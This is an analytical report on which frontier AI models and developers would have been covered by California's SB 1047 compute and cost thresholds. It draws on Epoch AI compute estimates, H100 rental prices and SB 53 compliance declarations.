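Reinforcement learning probably added little to the training compute of either model. According to Amodei, every developer was spending little on it at the start of 2025, and raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for large gains. Even $10 million, at $2 per chip-hour and 10 percent utilisation, would have bought only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, about 5 percent of the central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Amodei also said companies were working quickly to raise this spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond, so it is less safe to assume that reinforcement learning added little to models released later that year.

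### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and there is no similar cost statement for it. Epoch AI lists the model at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, one and a half times the trigger. Epoch labels the figure "Speculative" and says the true total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

Epoch AI estimates Opus 4's training compute by comparing it with other models. It starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it puts at 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations in this estimate. It thinks Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, may be a scaled-up version of that model, and lists it at 5.0 × 10^25. Opus 4 is larger than the Sonnet models, so Anthropic almost certainly used more compute to train it. Epoch AI says Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

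Only the last step suggests a total above the trigger, and it is the weakest. Epoch AI lists the two models used for comparison in that step, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, at 6.4 × 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which are a factor of seven apart and on opposite sides of the trigger. The earlier steps show that Opus 4 used more compute than the Sonnet models, but not how much more. To reach 10^26, it would have needed twice the estimate for Sonnet 4, or 2.5 to 10 times the compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on where in Epoch AI's range that model fell.

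Epoch AI's central estimate for Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 operations, is above the bill's trigger of 10^26, but its range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 is too wide to establish that the bill would have covered the model. If the true figure is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Opus 4 crossed the trigger is 50 percent, because 10^26 is the range's geometric mean. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere on a linear scale, the chance is 67 percent. The central estimate is in the upper part of the range, and Epoch AI's entry does not explain why.

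Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, which gives some reason to lean towards the higher figures. Opus 4 came out three months later, and it would have crossed the trigger at about three times the central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a modest reading of "much bigger". But Anthropic did not say which models it meant, and it may have been thinking of later ones.

Anthropic had enough chips to perform 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 it was using the equivalent of 209,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 145,000 to 298,000. A quarter of that capacity, at 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would perform 10^26 operations in about 56 days. At the low end of the interval, it would take 81 days.

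But the same calculation would have suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be over the trigger, and Anthropic, which released that model less than two months after the date of the estimate, says it was below it. A computing bill of $50 million would have been only 2 percent of the $2.5 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2024. Amodei says that AI companies also use their chips for research, and sometimes for larger models that are not yet ready or that need more than one attempt. A developer's resources therefore limit the size of its training runs, but for a company of this size the limit is so far above 10^26 that it is little help in judging whether any one model crossed the trigger.

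Performance also doesn't show whether the bill would have covered Opus 4. Transformer notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as Opus 4. But Epoch AI's whole range for Opus 4 is below Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, so knowing that Opus 4 is smaller doesn't narrow the range.

Opus 4 seems slightly more likely than not to have crossed the bill's threshold, but even a brief disclosure from Anthropic could reverse that judgment. Even if the model was covered, the duties due before training might not have applied, because a training run of several months before a May 2025 release could have begun before or after 1 January 2025.

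### Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading models of early 2025. Estimating their compute from benchmark scores was not a good option, because Gemini 2.0 Pro was too recent and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model.

Epoch AI concludes only that both models were probably trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably built on a model at least as capable as Gemini 2.0 Pro, which performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.5 Pro was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Google also had the hardware to train on this scale.

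The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is limited evidence of how much compute Gemini 2.5 Pro used, because a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. Amodei guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of four each year. At that rate, matching Gemini 1.5 Pro a year later would have taken 4 × 10^24 operations. The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro used even 10^25 operations therefore relies heavily on Google's resources and on the assumption that Google used them.

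There is also no upper bound on either model's training compute. To reach the trigger, either model would have needed a little over six times the compute estimated for Gemini 1.5 Pro. That would not be surprising, since Google may already have come within a factor of two of the trigger with Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023. But the estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is only a third of the estimate for the earlier Ultra, so Google's newer models did not always take more compute than its older ones.

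Chip estimates are even less help in deciding the question for Google than for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, had the equivalent of 420,000 H100s at the end of 2024, with a 90 percent interval of 214,000 to 775,000. The interval is wide largely because Epoch AI doesn't know how Google divided its chips between DeepMind and everything else. It calls its own assumption about DeepMind's share in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess". At 40 percent utilisation, a tenth of the central estimate would reach 10^26 operations in about 70 days, and half of it would reach 6.5 × 10^26 in 90 days. The same hardware could also easily have handled a run of 2 × 10^25, so the estimate can't show which of these sizes is right.

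According to Epoch AI's documentation, a proper hardware estimate needs the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the utilisation and the number format. The type matters especially for Google's own processors, the TPUs, because their speed has risen so much between generations. Suppose Google used 50,000 chips for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation. With TPUv4 chips, the kind it used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the total would be 4.8 × 10^25 operations, under half the trigger. With sixth-generation chips, which are nearly as fast as an H100, it would be about 1.6 × 10^26, above the trigger.

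A cost statement from Google would also be harder to use than one from Anthropic, because Google designs its own chips and pays no margin to an outside cloud provider. Epoch AI suggests that Google's cost may be under $1 for the equivalent of an H100-hour. At $1 an hour and 40 percent utilisation, $80 million buys 80 million hours, or 1.1 × 10^26 operations, so a model could cost Google "tens of millions" and still be over the compute trigger. It could also be over the cost trigger, because those hours would have been priced at cloud rates under the bill, and at $2 an hour they come to $160 million.

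### Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5

Even less evidence is available on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models of November 2025. There appears to be no well-founded public estimate of either model's training compute. Epoch AI's profile pages *Gemini 3 Pro* and *Claude Opus 4.5* rank them first and second, respectively, among the models it tracked when each came out, but a higher rank need not mean more training compute, as GPT-5 showed. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. This means only that it had not attributed a larger total to either model. Both could have used well over 10^26 operations without passing Grok 4.

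Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, found that Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than its rivals on a test of factual knowledge. Accuracy on this test tends to rise with a model's total number of parameters, so Gemini 3 Pro may be much larger than its competitors. But training compute depends on the active parameters, which made up only about a seventh of the total in Llama 4 Behemoth.

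The other hint is a guess in The Memo's *Special edition* (2025), a commentator's newsletter, that Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on 100 trillion tokens. With that much data, a model with 167 billion active parameters would reach the trigger in pre-training, and one with Behemoth's 288 billion would reach 1.7 × 10^26 operations. If the guess is close to right, Gemini 3 Pro probably crossed the trigger. But Google has not confirmed the token count, and the guess should carry little weight.

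There is little evidence about Claude Opus 4.5's training compute beyond Anthropic's growing supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing capacity rose nearly sixfold during 2025, to the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. That makes a training run above 10^26 operations more feasible, but the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reason not to infer that one took place.

### What disclosure would settle each case

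A model can be ruled out if either its training compute or its training cost is known to be below the bill's trigger, but ruling it in requires both to be above. Compute is the more useful figure to disclose for these models, because a model over the compute trigger would usually be over the cost trigger too. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million.

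A developer could settle the compute question by stating whether its total was above or below 10^26 and whether that total included reinforcement learning. It would not have to publish the exact total or the size of its model. When Anthropic made its statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it did not specify whether reinforcement learning was included, though this hardly matters for that model. The next table lists the minimum disclosure that would probably settle the question for each model.

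| Model | Current evidence | Disclosure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Comparison with other models, suggesting 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations | Whether pre-training and post-training together exceeded 10^26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Probably above 10^25, with no upper limit | Active parameters and training tokens |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably above 10^25, with no upper limit | Active parameters, training tokens and the compute used for reinforcement learning, or full hardware details |
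| Gemini 3 Pro | Hints about its size and data | Active parameters and training tokens, which might be enough to show that pre-training alone exceeded 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's total computing capacity | The total, and whether Anthropic pre-trained a new model or continued training an earlier one |

The last item matters because a model could also be covered through fine-tuning. If Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.5 by training Opus 4 further, and Opus 4 was covered, the new training would only have had to reach the lower fine-tuning thresholds. If Opus 4 was not covered, the compute for both rounds of training would probably have been added together, and the answer would again depend on how much Anthropic had used for Opus 4.

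## When the cost trigger would have excluded a model

SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute costs, so if computing became cheap enough, a developer could exceed the first threshold and still stay outside the law. In 2024 the two thresholds were close together. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, calculated that 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million on H100s, or $104 million with an allowance for crashes and mistakes. For A100s, Nvidia's previous generation, he calculated $119 million. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published these estimates in March, shortly before the bill gained its $100 million threshold.

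His cost figures for the same number of operations range from below the trigger to above it, depending on the inputs.

### The break-even price

The triggers coincide when computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations. Clouds rent chips by the hour, so the break-even price for a chip is the number of operations it performs in an hour, divided by 10^18. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation:

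989 × 10^12 × 40% × 3,600 seconds = 1.42 × 10^18 operations per GPU-hour

A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million GPU-hours, and costs more than $100 million only if each GPU-hour costs more than $1.42. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of utilisation and for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 can do twice as fast.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours, 16-bit | Break-even price, 16-bit | GPU-hours, 8-bit | Break-even price, 8-bit |
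|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 million | $0.71 | 70 million | $1.42 |
| 30% | 94 million | $1.07 | 47 million | $2.14 |
| 40% | 70 million | $1.42 | 35 million | $2.85 |
| 50% | 56 million | $1.78 | 28 million | $3.56 |

If the market price is below the break-even price, the least compute that would bring a model under the law is:

10^26 × (break-even price ÷ market price)

The cost trigger was more likely to exclude an efficient developer's model, because the developer needed fewer chip-hours for the same number of operations. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the trigger became less likely to exclude models as developers moved compute into it. At 10 percent utilisation, the 16-bit break-even price is only 36 cents an hour, well below any ordinary H100 rent.

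### 8-bit arithmetic

The bill counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so whether a model was covered could depend on its number format. With chips rented at $2 an hour and run at 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $70 million in 8-bit, so only the developer using 16-bit numbers would pass the cost trigger.

Clark's $69 million estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic. He warns that Nvidia's datasheet gives an 8-bit peak of 3,958 trillion operations a second, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity that is generally irrelevant to training. The correct peak for training is half that. Using the datasheet figure would have halved the estimated cost again, to about $35 million.

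The saving from 8-bit arithmetic also depends on whether utilisation stays the same when peak speed doubles. Clark assumes 40 percent and cites for comparison Google's claim of about 46 percent for PaLM, an earlier model not trained on H100s. Meta's two large runs suggest that 40 percent is hard to reach in 8-bit. Its chips averaged about 400 trillion operations a second on Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit and 390 trillion on Llama 4 Behemoth in 8-bit, so 8-bit arithmetic saved nothing per operation. At Behemoth's speed, 10^26 operations take 71 million GPU-hours, and the break-even price is $1.40 per GPU-hour.

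Behemoth is only one case, and other developers may have trained more efficiently. Its mixture-of-experts design may have slowed training by moving more data between chips. The 8-bit column at 40 percent is best read as what a very efficient run could achieve, and most real runs would fall between the figures for the two formats.

### H100 rental prices from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a composite price index and a one-year contract price range. The index combines prices from many clouds and marketplaces and gives the large clouds more weight. The contract range runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The last two columns apply the midpoint of that range to 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation.

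| Start of training | Composite index | One-year contract | Cost in 16-bit | Cost in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 | $214 million | $107 million |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $209 million | $104 million |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 | $197 million | $98 million |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 | $165 million | $82 million |
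| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $140 million | $70 million |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 | $137 million | $68 million |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $119 million | $60 million |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $125 million | $62 million |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $165 million | $82 million |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 | $169 million | $84 million |

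At one-year prices, the cost trigger would never have excluded a 16-bit run at 40 percent utilisation. Even at $1.45 per GPU-hour, the bottom of the range for October 2025, 10^26 operations cost $102 million. In 8-bit arithmetic, the cost fell below $100 million in early 2024 and to $60 million by October 2025. A developer starting an 8-bit run that month would have needed about 1.7 × 10^26 operations for the law to cover the model.

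Short-term rental prices varied more. Cheah recalls in *$2 H100s* that H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour and went for more than $8 during the shortage of 2023. By the start of 2024 several providers charged about $2.85, and by that August small blocks of time cost $1 to $2.

Then the price of renting an H100 rose, which few people had expected of an ageing chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the increase in one-year contracts, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, to demand from AI agents and media generation, while higher memory prices held back new servers. Figures from the data company Silicon Data, reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), show the H100 rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. In October it was $2.77, according to Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. At that price, 10^26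 operations cost $194 million in 16-bit arithmetic and $97 million in 8-bit, almost exactly the same as in early 2024.

For about two years, an efficient 8-bit training run could meet the compute trigger but cost too little to meet the cost trigger. The 2026 shortage closed most of that cost gap for developers still training on H100s.

### Newer chips

A newer chip lowers the cost of training only if its speed increases by a larger factor than its rental price. Silicon Data's October price for the B200, which is one generation newer than the H100, was $5.86 an hour, or 2.1 times the H100's. A B200 would therefore have lowered the cost per operation only if it trained more than 2.1 times as fast as an H100.

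Newer chips probably did lower the cost of training. The think tank IFP estimates that clusters of older-generation chips could match the best American clusters, but that training on them would cost roughly 50 percent more. The same training would therefore cost about a third less on the newer chips. If renters got the full saving, the October 2026 figures would fall from $194 million to about $130 million in 16-bit arithmetic, and from $97 million to $65 million in 8-bit. But the estimate compares the cost of whole clusters, and cloud providers have little reason to pass on savings during a shortage.

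Data on 2026 rental prices conflict over whether the H100 or the B200 rose faster. Silicon Data has the H100 rising faster than the B200, which went from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. Data from Ornn, a compute broker, show the B200 up 120 percent since January and the H100 up 35 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

### The models closest to the cost trigger

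The $100 million cost trigger would not have excluded xAI's Grok 3 or Grok 4, which cost several times that amount on any plausible assumptions, and GPT-4.5 probably did too. Among the 2025 models with compute estimates, Claude Opus 4 is the only one the trigger might have excluded. Epoch AI's central estimate for it is 1.5 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilisation and the one-year rental price of early 2025, about $1.95 per GPU-hour, that would cost $205 million in 16-bit arithmetic but only $103 million in 8-bit. At 50 percent utilisation, the 8-bit cost drops to $82 million.

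H100 prices only approximate Anthropic's costs, because the company also uses chips from Amazon and Google. Still, Opus 4 could have met the compute trigger but not the cost trigger. The odds that the bill would have covered it were already close to even, and this possibility lowers them slightly.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra: above the cost trigger, below the compute trigger

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra shows the opposite mismatch. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 is usually quoted as putting the computing cost of training it at about $191 million, nearly twice the cost trigger. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 5.0 × 10^25 operations, half the compute trigger. If both figures are right, the bill would not have covered the model.

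The $191 million is based on historical cloud prices and can be roughly checked against the hardware. A TPUv4 has a peak of 275 trillion operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation the training would have taken 126 million chip-hours, at about $1.51 per chip-hour. That is $3.82 per 10^18 operations, nearly four times the price at which a run would reach both triggers at once. At that price, a run on these chips would have passed the cost trigger at 2.6 × 10^25 operations.

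Google itself paid far less. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the cost of Gemini Ultra at $30 million by counting only the value that the chips lost during training, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year. Their formula is approximately:

cost = value per chip at the start × chip-years of training × 0.32

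By their method, a TPUv4 costs about $10,400 to buy, including its share of the server and network, and is worth $5,500 after two years of depreciation. The 126 million chip-hours are about 14,400 chip-years, so the hardware cost is roughly $25 million before electricity, close to their total.

Cottier and colleagues find that costs based on cloud prices are on average about twice the owner's cost, so a gap of more than six times is unusual. Google makes its own chips and has never sold them, so the estimate of what they cost it is especially uncertain. Cottier and colleagues prefer the owner's cost as a measure of what developers actually spend. SB 1047 used cloud prices regardless of who owned the hardware, so if the gap of more than six times held for other runs, one that cost Google about $16 million would have reached the $100 million trigger.

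### What "average market prices" left open

The California Legislature told developers to use "the average market prices of cloud compute" but did not say which market. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100 rental prices in July 2026 ranging from $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces to $12.29 an hour on demand from the largest providers. At those prices, 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation would cost between $97 million and $863 million.

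Neither extreme is a plausible average, but more reasonable measures also differ. In the first quarter of 2024, SemiAnalysis's composite index was about twice the midpoint for one-year contracts, so an efficient 8-bit run cost $203 million at the index price and $98 million at the contract midpoint. There was still a gap in October 2026, when the cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The same run would have cost $158 million at Nebius's new price and $97 million at Silicon Data's index price.

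Contract prices seem the natural choice for a run lasting months, but buyers and sellers negotiate them privately. SemiAnalysis says that most rentals by value are contracts, and that providers change their posted on-demand prices only occasionally. One-year contract prices are the best documented, but they reflect demand from other customers, while AI companies dominate the four- and five-year deals. The one-year price therefore isn't quite what a developer of covered models would have paid. Cluster size also affects the price. In 2024 Cheah expected large clusters with fast networking to keep renting for at least $2.90 an hour even as small blocks sold for under $2, and nobody could have trained a covered model on small blocks.

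At times one of these markets had no price to average. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Price indices can also move in opposite directions. That winter, one-year contract prices rose while Ornn's H100 price fell to about 23 percent below its January level, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

Google's chips are also hard to price, because customers can rent only some of them. For a chip with no public rental price, a developer might have used the price of the same computing on a chip that had one. On Nvidia H100s at 40 percent utilisation, Gemini Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25 operations would take 35 million GPU-hours, which would cost $107 million at the one-year price of early 2023. The same training would cost $191 million at cloud rates for Google's chips, and a developer could have defended either figure.

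The bill also based cost on a number of operations, but cloud providers charge by the hour. Converting operations to hours requires a utilisation rate, which the bill did not specify. The obvious basis is the hours the developer actually used. Assuming that every chip ran at its theoretical peak would cut the calculated cost of a 16-bit run at $2 an hour from $140 million to $56 million, but no large run reaches that peak, and a court would probably have rejected the assumption.

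The bill left all of this to the developer to assess, as long as it did so "reasonably". A company near the cost threshold would have had good reason to choose the index with lower prices, and the Attorney General would have had to show that the choice was unreasonable, not just that a better one existed. Outsiders had little to check the developer's assessment against. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, says in finanzen.ch's *Aktien im Fokus* (2026) that for years two companies could pay extremely different prices for identical capacity without knowing who had the better deal.

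According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rental prices from 5 October 2026, which would give computing its first public reference price. But Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that CME has postponed the launch and still lacks regulatory approval. It adds that regulators are asking for comment on these contracts, and that the biggest question is whether computing is uniform enough to trade this way. SB 1047's drafters had assumed that computing was uniform enough for its prices to be averaged.

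### The argument over the dollar floor

Supporters wanted the $100 million floor because it kept small companies out of the bill's scope. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) cites the floor in response to the criticism that the bill would impose exorbitant costs on startups. Only the legislature could change the figure, so startups could rely on it even if the state agency later changed the compute trigger. Basing the test on market prices also made it harder for large companies to avoid the bill through discounts or creative accounting.

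The June 2024 amendments dropped the earlier draft's alternative performance test and required a model to meet both the $100 million cost threshold and the 10^26 operations threshold. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi, who supported stricter rules, called the 10^26 requirement "dead" and wrote, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." He relied on Clark's estimate of about $70 million and expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million within the year, after which the compute needed for coverage would keep rising as chips improved.

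Judged by H100 prices, he was right about the most efficient 8-bit runs but wrong about 16-bit runs, for which 10^26 operations was still the threshold that decided coverage. He also did not foresee that rental prices would rise again in 2026. His broader point still holds, because a fixed sum buys more computing whenever a cheaper generation of chips arrives, and the bill's inflation adjustment would also have raised the sum.

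thezvi also conceded that the practical loss might be small. The largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million, and a developer spending less would probably be following others who had already trained something bigger. The earlier draft would have exempted many of those followers anyway, provided that they could reasonably exclude the possibility that their models had hazardous capabilities. Under the final text, a follower below the floor would not have had to show anything.

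## How many models and developers would have been covered

By the end of 2025, SB 1047 would almost certainly have covered one developer, xAI, and probably two others. It would probably have covered at least three models and could have covered ten or more. The next table gives the training compute for the main cases as a multiple of the bill's trigger of 10^26 operations, with the range of outside estimates in brackets. Costs are at cloud prices, and "confidence" refers to the compute figure.

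| Model | Release | Compute (trigger = 1) | Cost | Confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | February 2024 | 0.50 (0.23–1.1) | $107–191 million | Low | Probably not |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.38 (0.1–0.5) | About $80 million | Low | Probably not |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.36 (0.1–0.4) | A few tens of millions | Medium | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 0.38 (0.38–0.5) | About $85 million | High | No |
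| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 0.30 | About $55 million | Medium | Probably not |
| o1 | 2024 | Up to 0.65 | Unknown | Low | Probably not |
| Sora, Veo 2 | 2024 | Above 0.1, no upper limit | Unknown | Very low | Probably not |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 2025 | Above 0.1, no upper limit | Unknown | Very low | Undecidable |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 (2.5–4.6) | $300–600 million | Medium | Covered |
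| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.34 (0.11–1.0) | A few tens of millions | Medium | No |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 (0.64–4.6) | $200–750 million | Low | Probably covered |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Above 0.1, no upper limit | Unknown | Very low | Undecidable |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025 | 0.52 (0.38–0.69) | About $75 million | Medium | Probably not |
| o3 | April 2025 | Below 0.63 | Unknown | Low | Probably not |
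| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 (0.5–2) | $80–205 million | Very low | Undecidable |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 (0.9–5) | About $490 million | Low | Covered, probably as a separate model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.5 (0.2–1.5) | About $160 million | Low | Probably not |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | November and December 2025 | No estimate | Unknown | None | Undecidable |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No estimate | Unknown | None | Undecidable |
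| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | No estimate | Unknown | None | Undecidable |

Some of the ranges are Epoch AI's own, and others come from varying the utilisation or applying a method's average error. The costs for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-2 and Behemoth assume H100s rented at one-year prices from around the time of training.

Only Grok 3 would almost certainly have been a covered model in its own right. Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 probably would have been too, for a total of three. If all seven undecidable models also qualified, the total would be ten. It could be slightly higher, because the estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Behemoth and GPT-5 are each only about a factor of two below the trigger, though it would be surprising if all three estimates were that far off.

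Other companies are unlikely to add much to the count for this period. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 operations, and the largest estimate for a company outside the five in the table is 3.6 × 10^25, for GLM-4-Plus from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

### Counting developers

By 1 January 2025, when SB 1047 would have taken effect, xAI would already have had a covered model, and OpenAI probably would have too. No developer had yet released a model that clearly qualified, but the bill's definition did not depend on release. xAI had nearly finished pre-training Grok 3 by 31 December. Even 200,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would have added only about 7 × 10^24 operations a day in early January, so the run must have passed 10^26 operations before the new year. OpenAI had probably finished training GPT-4.5 in September.

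| | End of 2024, released models | End of 2024, trained models | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm minimum | 0 | 1 (xAI) | 1 (xAI) |
| Best estimate | 0 | 2 (xAI, OpenAI) | 3 (xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic) |
| Plausible maximum | 2 (Google, OpenAI) | 3 (xAI, OpenAI, Google) | 5 (also Google, Meta) |

Meta is the least likely of the five developers to have been covered, because its Behemoth model would have needed nearly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training to qualify. The best estimate includes Anthropic mainly because of what it said in December 2025 about SB 53, a later California law.

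Models and developers need separate counts partly because some of the bill's duties would have applied to each model and others to each developer. If xAI had two covered models in use and OpenAI had one, the Attorney General would have received three statements of compliance a year, but only two companies would have needed an auditor.

A developer counts if any one of its models qualifies, so it can also be easier to tell whether a company would have been covered than whether a particular model would have been. Google has three undecidable models in the table. If each had an even chance of being covered, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one qualified would be 7 in 8. The chances are not really independent, because Google may have built one model on another or trained them at a similar scale. But even if the three were either all covered or all exempt, the probability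 for Google would be no lower than for any single model.

### Company declarations under SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review), uses the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations. Its main requirement is that "large frontier developers" publish a framework on their websites (California Governor's Office, 2025). A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million. A company that publishes a framework to comply with SB 53 therefore implies that it has crossed the compute threshold or expects to.

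At least three companies have done this. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to give details, on 19 December 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic refers to "frontier AI developers like ourselves" and says its new Frontier Compliance Framework will serve as its compliance framework for SB 53. At the end of that month, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) stated that it complied with the law, and xAI issued a new version in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. OpenAI describes it as the company's "Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, and it applies to frontier models as that law defines them.

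Google and Meta have also updated their safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. These updates are little evidence that either company had crossed 10^26 operations, because companies began publishing such frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and many did so without training anything near that threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework, including Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. None of those four has a model on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

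The declarations are better evidence about the companies than about the models of 2025. xAI's adds almost no information, because Grok 3 had already crossed California's threshold. OpenAI's is consistent with GPT-4.5 having been above the threshold, but by May 2026 the company could have been referring to any of several later models. OpenAI's framework also covers models that pose "systemic risk" under European law, for which the compute threshold is only 10^25, so a model could be subject to the framework and still be well below California's threshold.

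Anthropic's declaration is more useful, because there is little other evidence about its largest models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 by the time it called itself a frontier developer, and it would have had less reason to do so if none of its models had used more than 10^26 operations. But ArentFox Schiff's *California Enacts Comprehensive AI Safety Law* explains that SB 53 also applies to developers that have "begun training" a model above the threshold, so Anthropic might have been thinking of a model it released in 2026. SB 53 also counts later training towards a model's total and has no cost test, so a frontier model under that law might not have been a covered model under SB 1047. Anthropic may also have declared itself out of caution, since it already published most of this material voluntarily.

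This evidence does not settle whether SB 1047 would have covered Opus 4 or Opus 4.5, but it makes it more likely that the bill would have applied to Anthropic by the end of 2025. If Anthropic had begun a training run above 10^26 operations that year, it would have had to meet the bill's pre-training requirements, even if it did not release the model until 2026.

A company's silence under SB 53 would be weaker evidence about whether SB 1047 would have covered its models, because SB 53 applies only to "foundation models". According to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack, these must be trained on broad data and designed for general output. SB 1047 had no such limit, so a very large video generator, for example, might have fallen under SB 1047 but not SB 53.

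### Published counts in 2025

Kumar and Manning (2025) wrote in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that, as of April 2025, two publicly available models were above 10^26 operations and about 30 were above 10^25. They credited Epoch AI for the numbers and did not name the two models.

One of the two models was presumably Grok 3, which Epoch AI called the first model in its dataset above the trigger. The other was most likely GPT-4.5, since Anthropic did not release Claude Opus 4 until May. But Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 below the trigger and only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 above it, so the two counts may refer to different models even though their totals match.

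After Newsom signed SB 53, several organisations published counts of the models above its threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October that outside analysts put only a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (Shen and Lim), an explainer from Australia's United States Studies Centre, gives the number as three. Its chart, based on Epoch AI's data, labels GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4, which are probably those three. The table here marks the same three as covered or probably covered, but this is not independent confirmation, because the explainer and the table both rely heavily on Epoch AI.

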